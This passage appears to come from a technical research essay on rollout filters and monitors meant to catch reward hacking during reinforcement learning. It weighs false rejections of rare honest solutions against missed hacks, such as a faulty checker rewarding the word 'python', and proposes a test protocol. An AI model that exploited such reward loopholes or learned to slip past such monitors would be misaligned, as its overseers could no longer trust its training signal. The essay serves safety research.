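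Such losses can be concentrated in a small share of test images. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang identified training images that each strongly helped models recognise a similar test image. Removing these images, which numbered at most 1,015 or about 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images that had benefited from them fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

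The memorisation score is a form of self-influence, the quantity TracIn used to find wrong labels. A filter that rejects samples with high self-influence would therefore also reject many of these useful images.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that the theory may not apply to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that rare samples can have wider benefits, because a model can combine what it learned from several of them.

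### Filters that keep the easy samples

Small-loss filters for mislabelled data treat difficulty as evidence of error. Neural networks usually learn common patterns before they fit wrong labels, so a low loss early in training suggests that a label is correct. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks, and each selects its lowest-loss samples to train the other. *A Survey of Dataset Refinement for Problems in Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) notes that low-loss samples tend to be easy, and that these filters ignore many hard samples that would improve the model.

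*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes an extreme case. In a collection of skin images with 20% label noise, the correctly labelled samples in two rare classes had higher losses than most mislabelled samples. Co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled samples in both classes early in training, and the model's accuracy on those classes was zero.

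A partial solution is to compare losses only among similar samples. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) finds that losses may not be comparable between classes, so its method selects the lowest-loss samples within each class. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) also gives some high-loss samples a chance of being selected.

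For rollouts, developers could compare each success only with successes on problems of similar difficulty, rather than with those across the whole batch. The filter would then be less likely to reject every success on the hardest problems, but it would still need another way to recognise hacks. Rejecting every surprising reward is not a suitable way, because that rule kept the agent from learning the best policy when Opryshko and colleagues tried it.

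### How language models lose rare solutions

Reinforcement learning can make a model lose rare solutions even without a filter. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update misses them. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and uses a particular rare solution with probability $q$, which is part of $p$. In a group of $N$ rollouts, the chance that the rewards are mixed but no rollout uses the rare solution is

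$$(1-q)^N - (p-q)^N - (1-p)^N$$

The first term is the chance that the rare solution does not appear. The other two remove the cases where every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because GRPO learns nothing from those groups. If $p$ is 50% and $q$ is 2%, the result is 48% for a group of 2, 84% for a group of 8, and 52% for a group of 32. The result is lower for a group of 2 because small groups often produce no update, and lower for a group of 32 because large groups often include the rare solution. A filter that rejected half of the rare solutions would raise the figure for a group of 32 to 72%.

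If the group doesn't include the rare solution, an update can also make that solution less likely, because the model shifts probability towards the solutions in the group. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with groups of 8. The share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 10.9% to 37.3%. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 70.5% to 64.1%, a drop that the single-attempt results don't show.

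Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the group's success rate and $\gamma$ is a positive constant, so groups with many successes count for less. This raised the two figures to 38.6% and 70.3%, but ordinary GRPO with a lower learning rate reached 37.8% and 69.2%, so smaller updates may explain much of the recovery on these problems. Because the weights depend only on rewards, F-GRPO would also favour the first hacks on hard problems.

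False rejections and missed hacks can do very different amounts of harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments with faulty rewards, finds that random errors mostly delay learning, while errors the model can exploit may stop or reverse it. In one experiment, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" caused accuracy to fall from 85.6% to 0.6%. This is a reason to accept some random false rejections in exchange for stopping a hack. But if a filter always rejects the same kind of solution, its errors are not random, and further training may never recover the lost improvement.

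### When extreme rewards are mostly error

A very high reward may come from an excellent solution or from a large error in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this by writing the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the intended reward and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls so slowly with size that huge errors are rare but not negligible, and light-tailed if its probability falls much faster.

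Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that we keep only samples whose proxy reward is at least $t$. As $t$ rises, Kwa and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U\ge t] \to \begin{cases}\mathbb{E}[V] & \text{if the error is heavy-tailed}\\ \infty & \text{if the error is light-tailed}\end{cases}$$

With heavy-tailed errors, the samples with the highest rewards are eventually no better than average. This result also requires large values of $V$ to be sufficiently rarer than large errors. With light-tailed errors, a higher reward continues to indicate higher quality, provided that $V$ has no upper limit.

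A simple example with rare, large errors imitates a heavy tail. Suppose that intended reward and ordinary error both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the second case below, one rollout in 1,000 also receives an undeserved 10 points:

| Proxy reward above | Average intended reward, ordinary errors only | Average intended reward, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
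| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

A filter that rejected surprisingly high rewards would remove the best samples when errors are ordinary. When errors are rare but large, rejecting everything above 7 would block little genuine improvement on average, though it could still reject a real breakthrough.

Developers can find out which case they face by having people grade the quality of samples at several reward levels. If quality keeps rising with reward, a high reward alone is no reason to reject a sample. If quality levels off or falls above a certain reward, the filter should reject samples above that level or send them for a more careful check.

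Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. But the theorem that makes light tails reassuring also assumes that errors are independent of quality, and errors from reward hacking are not. In their counterexample, the error has a standard deviation of 2 for samples of middling quality and is zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet the middling samples get the highest rewards.

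Rewards of 0 or 1 have no extreme values, so the important quantity is how often honest attempts succeed. Suppose the model hacks in 1% of its attempts at every problem. If honest solutions make up 50% of attempts, only 2% of successes are hacks. If they make up 1%, half of the successes are hacks, and if they make up 0.1%, 91% are. A success on a very hard problem is more likely to be a hack, but also more valuable if it is honest. Such successes are rare, so developers may be able to check them by hand instead of rejecting them automatically.

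### A test protocol

A fair test needs a task with a loophole that developers can open or close. They train the model with the loophole open and closed, and in each case with no filter, with the real filter and with a random filter. The random filter drops as many rollouts at each step as the real one. For a filter that penalises, the random version penalises equally many. Each comparison answers a different question:

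| First setup | Second setup | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no filter | No loophole, no filter | Harm from the loophole |
| Loophole, real filter | Loophole, no filter | Total effect of the filter |
| Loophole, real filter | Loophole, random filter | Benefit of choosing which rollouts to reject |
| No loophole, real filter | No loophole, no filter | Learning lost when there are no hacks to catch |
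| No loophole, real filter | No loophole, random filter | Whether the rejected rollouts were more valuable than average |
| Loophole, real filter | No loophole, no filter | Loss that remains despite the filter |

The random filter is necessary because dropping rollouts changes the size of the updates as well as their content. The lower learning rate in the F-GRPO experiment shows that update size alone can affect the results. If the real filter mostly drops successes, the random one should drop the same number of successes.

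A baseline run that closes the loophole should change nothing else. In *Steering RL Training*, closing the loophole also removed the test function's name from the prompt. This makes it harder to interpret the surprising result that models trained with a perfect monitor outperformed the model trained without the loophole.

Developers should repeat every setup with several random seeds, because a hack often either spreads widely or hardly at all. If no hacking breaks out in three runs, the risk per run could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). Ten clean runs lower that limit to 26%. The runs also need to be long enough to show whether the filter prevents a hack or only delays it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, hacking began on average 70 steps later with easy problems than with hard ones.

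The report should cover four results:

- **Intended performance**, with the loophole closed, for single attempts and for many attempts at each problem.
- **Hacking rate**, with the loophole open, for each seed as well as on average.
- **False rejections by difficulty.** Before training, developers can sort the problems by how often the model solves them. They then report the share of honest successes that the filter rejects at each level, with first solutions counted separately.
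- **Compute**, including the cost of scoring and of any discarded training.

Hacking rates alone can be misleading. Khalifa and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which asks the model to hack during training and removes that instruction afterwards. Both inoculation prompting and penalties brought hacking below 20%, but inoculation prompting preserved less of the model's honest performance.

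Counting false rejections requires reliable labels, and a stricter set of tests may not provide them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), 2,821 programs earned a reward from weak tests but failed stricter ones. An audit confirmed that only 48% of them (confidence interval 36% to 60%) were wrong. In other cases, the stricter tests were faulty or the program ran out of time. A developer who counted every failure as a hack would miss some false rejections.

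The protocol is affordable for a small model. In *Steering RL Training*, a run with a probe took about 3.5 hours and cost about $60. At that price, ten runs of each of the six setups would cost about $3,600. It would cost far more for a frontier model, so developers would probably have to test the filter on smaller models first.

### What published tests leave out

The most commonly omitted test is running the filter without the loophole. Both *Steering RL Training* and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* train with and without the loophole, but they test their monitors only when the loophole is present. Their results therefore combine the benefit of stopping hacks with the harm from false rejections. Wu and Tang ran Advantage Modification without the loophole and found almost no loss, but they did not break the result down by difficulty.

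Random filters are also rare in tests with loopholes. *Steering RL Training* has none. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* includes a simulated monitor with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance. But this monitor flags about half of all rollouts, many more than a real monitor would flag early in training.

Studies of gradient filters more often include a random-selection baseline, but they don't include a loophole. Yang and colleagues compared GradAlign with random selection, and in one test the model trained with random selection got worse after step 120. They attribute this decline to continued training on noisy data, so training for longer would not have closed the gap. Shu and colleagues used a random filter that always dropped half of the rollouts, while the share their own filter dropped grew during training. Part of the difference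 in results between their two filters could therefore come from how many rollouts each dropped and when.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares training on filtered tasks with training on 3,500 randomly chosen tasks, some of which had faulty scoring. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on average. However, some of the faults rewarded cheating and others denied reward to correct solutions, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from preventing cheating.

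Published error margins can also leave out the differences between training runs. Shu and colleagues calculated theirs by running the trained model five times, which measures how much its answers vary but not whether training again would produce an equally good model. *Steering RL Training* averaged three training runs for each problem before testing for significance across problems. This accounts for the choice of problems, but it can make a result look more certain than three training runs justify.
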